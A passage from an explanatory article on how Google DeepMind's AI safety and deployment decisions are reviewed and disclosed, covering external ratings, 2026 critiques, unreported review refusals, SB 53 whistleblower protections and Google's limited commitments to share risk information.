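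SaferAI, a French non-profit that scores how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, was harsher. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic scored highest, with 35%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". Both July ratings came before version 3.0 of the Framework and before Google publicly named the Launch Review forum, so they are a poor guide to the present arrangements.

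The 2026 critiques are more specific about decisions but don't give scores. The GovAI researcher, writing about version 3.1, complained that Google had not said who could stop a deployment. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines Gemini 3 Pro's card and Framework report among others, proposes testing whether a reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, the public gets a summary of the company's judgement with "only partial traceability to the decision record".

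### What stays invisible

The largest gap in the public record is the number of refusals. Google counted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, but that count doesn't show how many ended in refusal. The known refusals, such as the lending project and the drone contest, are the ones Google chose to describe or reporters uncovered. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether reviewers stopped dozens of other projects or none.

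Outsiders learn about dissent mainly when somebody resigns or leaks. SB 53 should help a little, since it protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who tests models for weapons risks, but probably not a product reviewer who thinks a hiring tool is unfair. The reviewer would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

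The conditions attached to an approval are almost as hard to see. A model card may list safeguards without showing which ones the approval depended on. Google's promise to disclose problems is also narrow. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share information with governments where that would help. It says it may also tell other outside organisations, but it doesn't promise to tell the public or the customers building on the model.

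Google also hasn't published an example of a product reviewer asking the frontier testers a question, or of testers warning a product team not to remove a filter, though such exchanges may happen every week. Unlike its patients, a hospital group negotiating to buy the laboratory assistant would have an opportunity to ask for written confirmation that the weapons experts had approved the looser filter and the connection to the robot.
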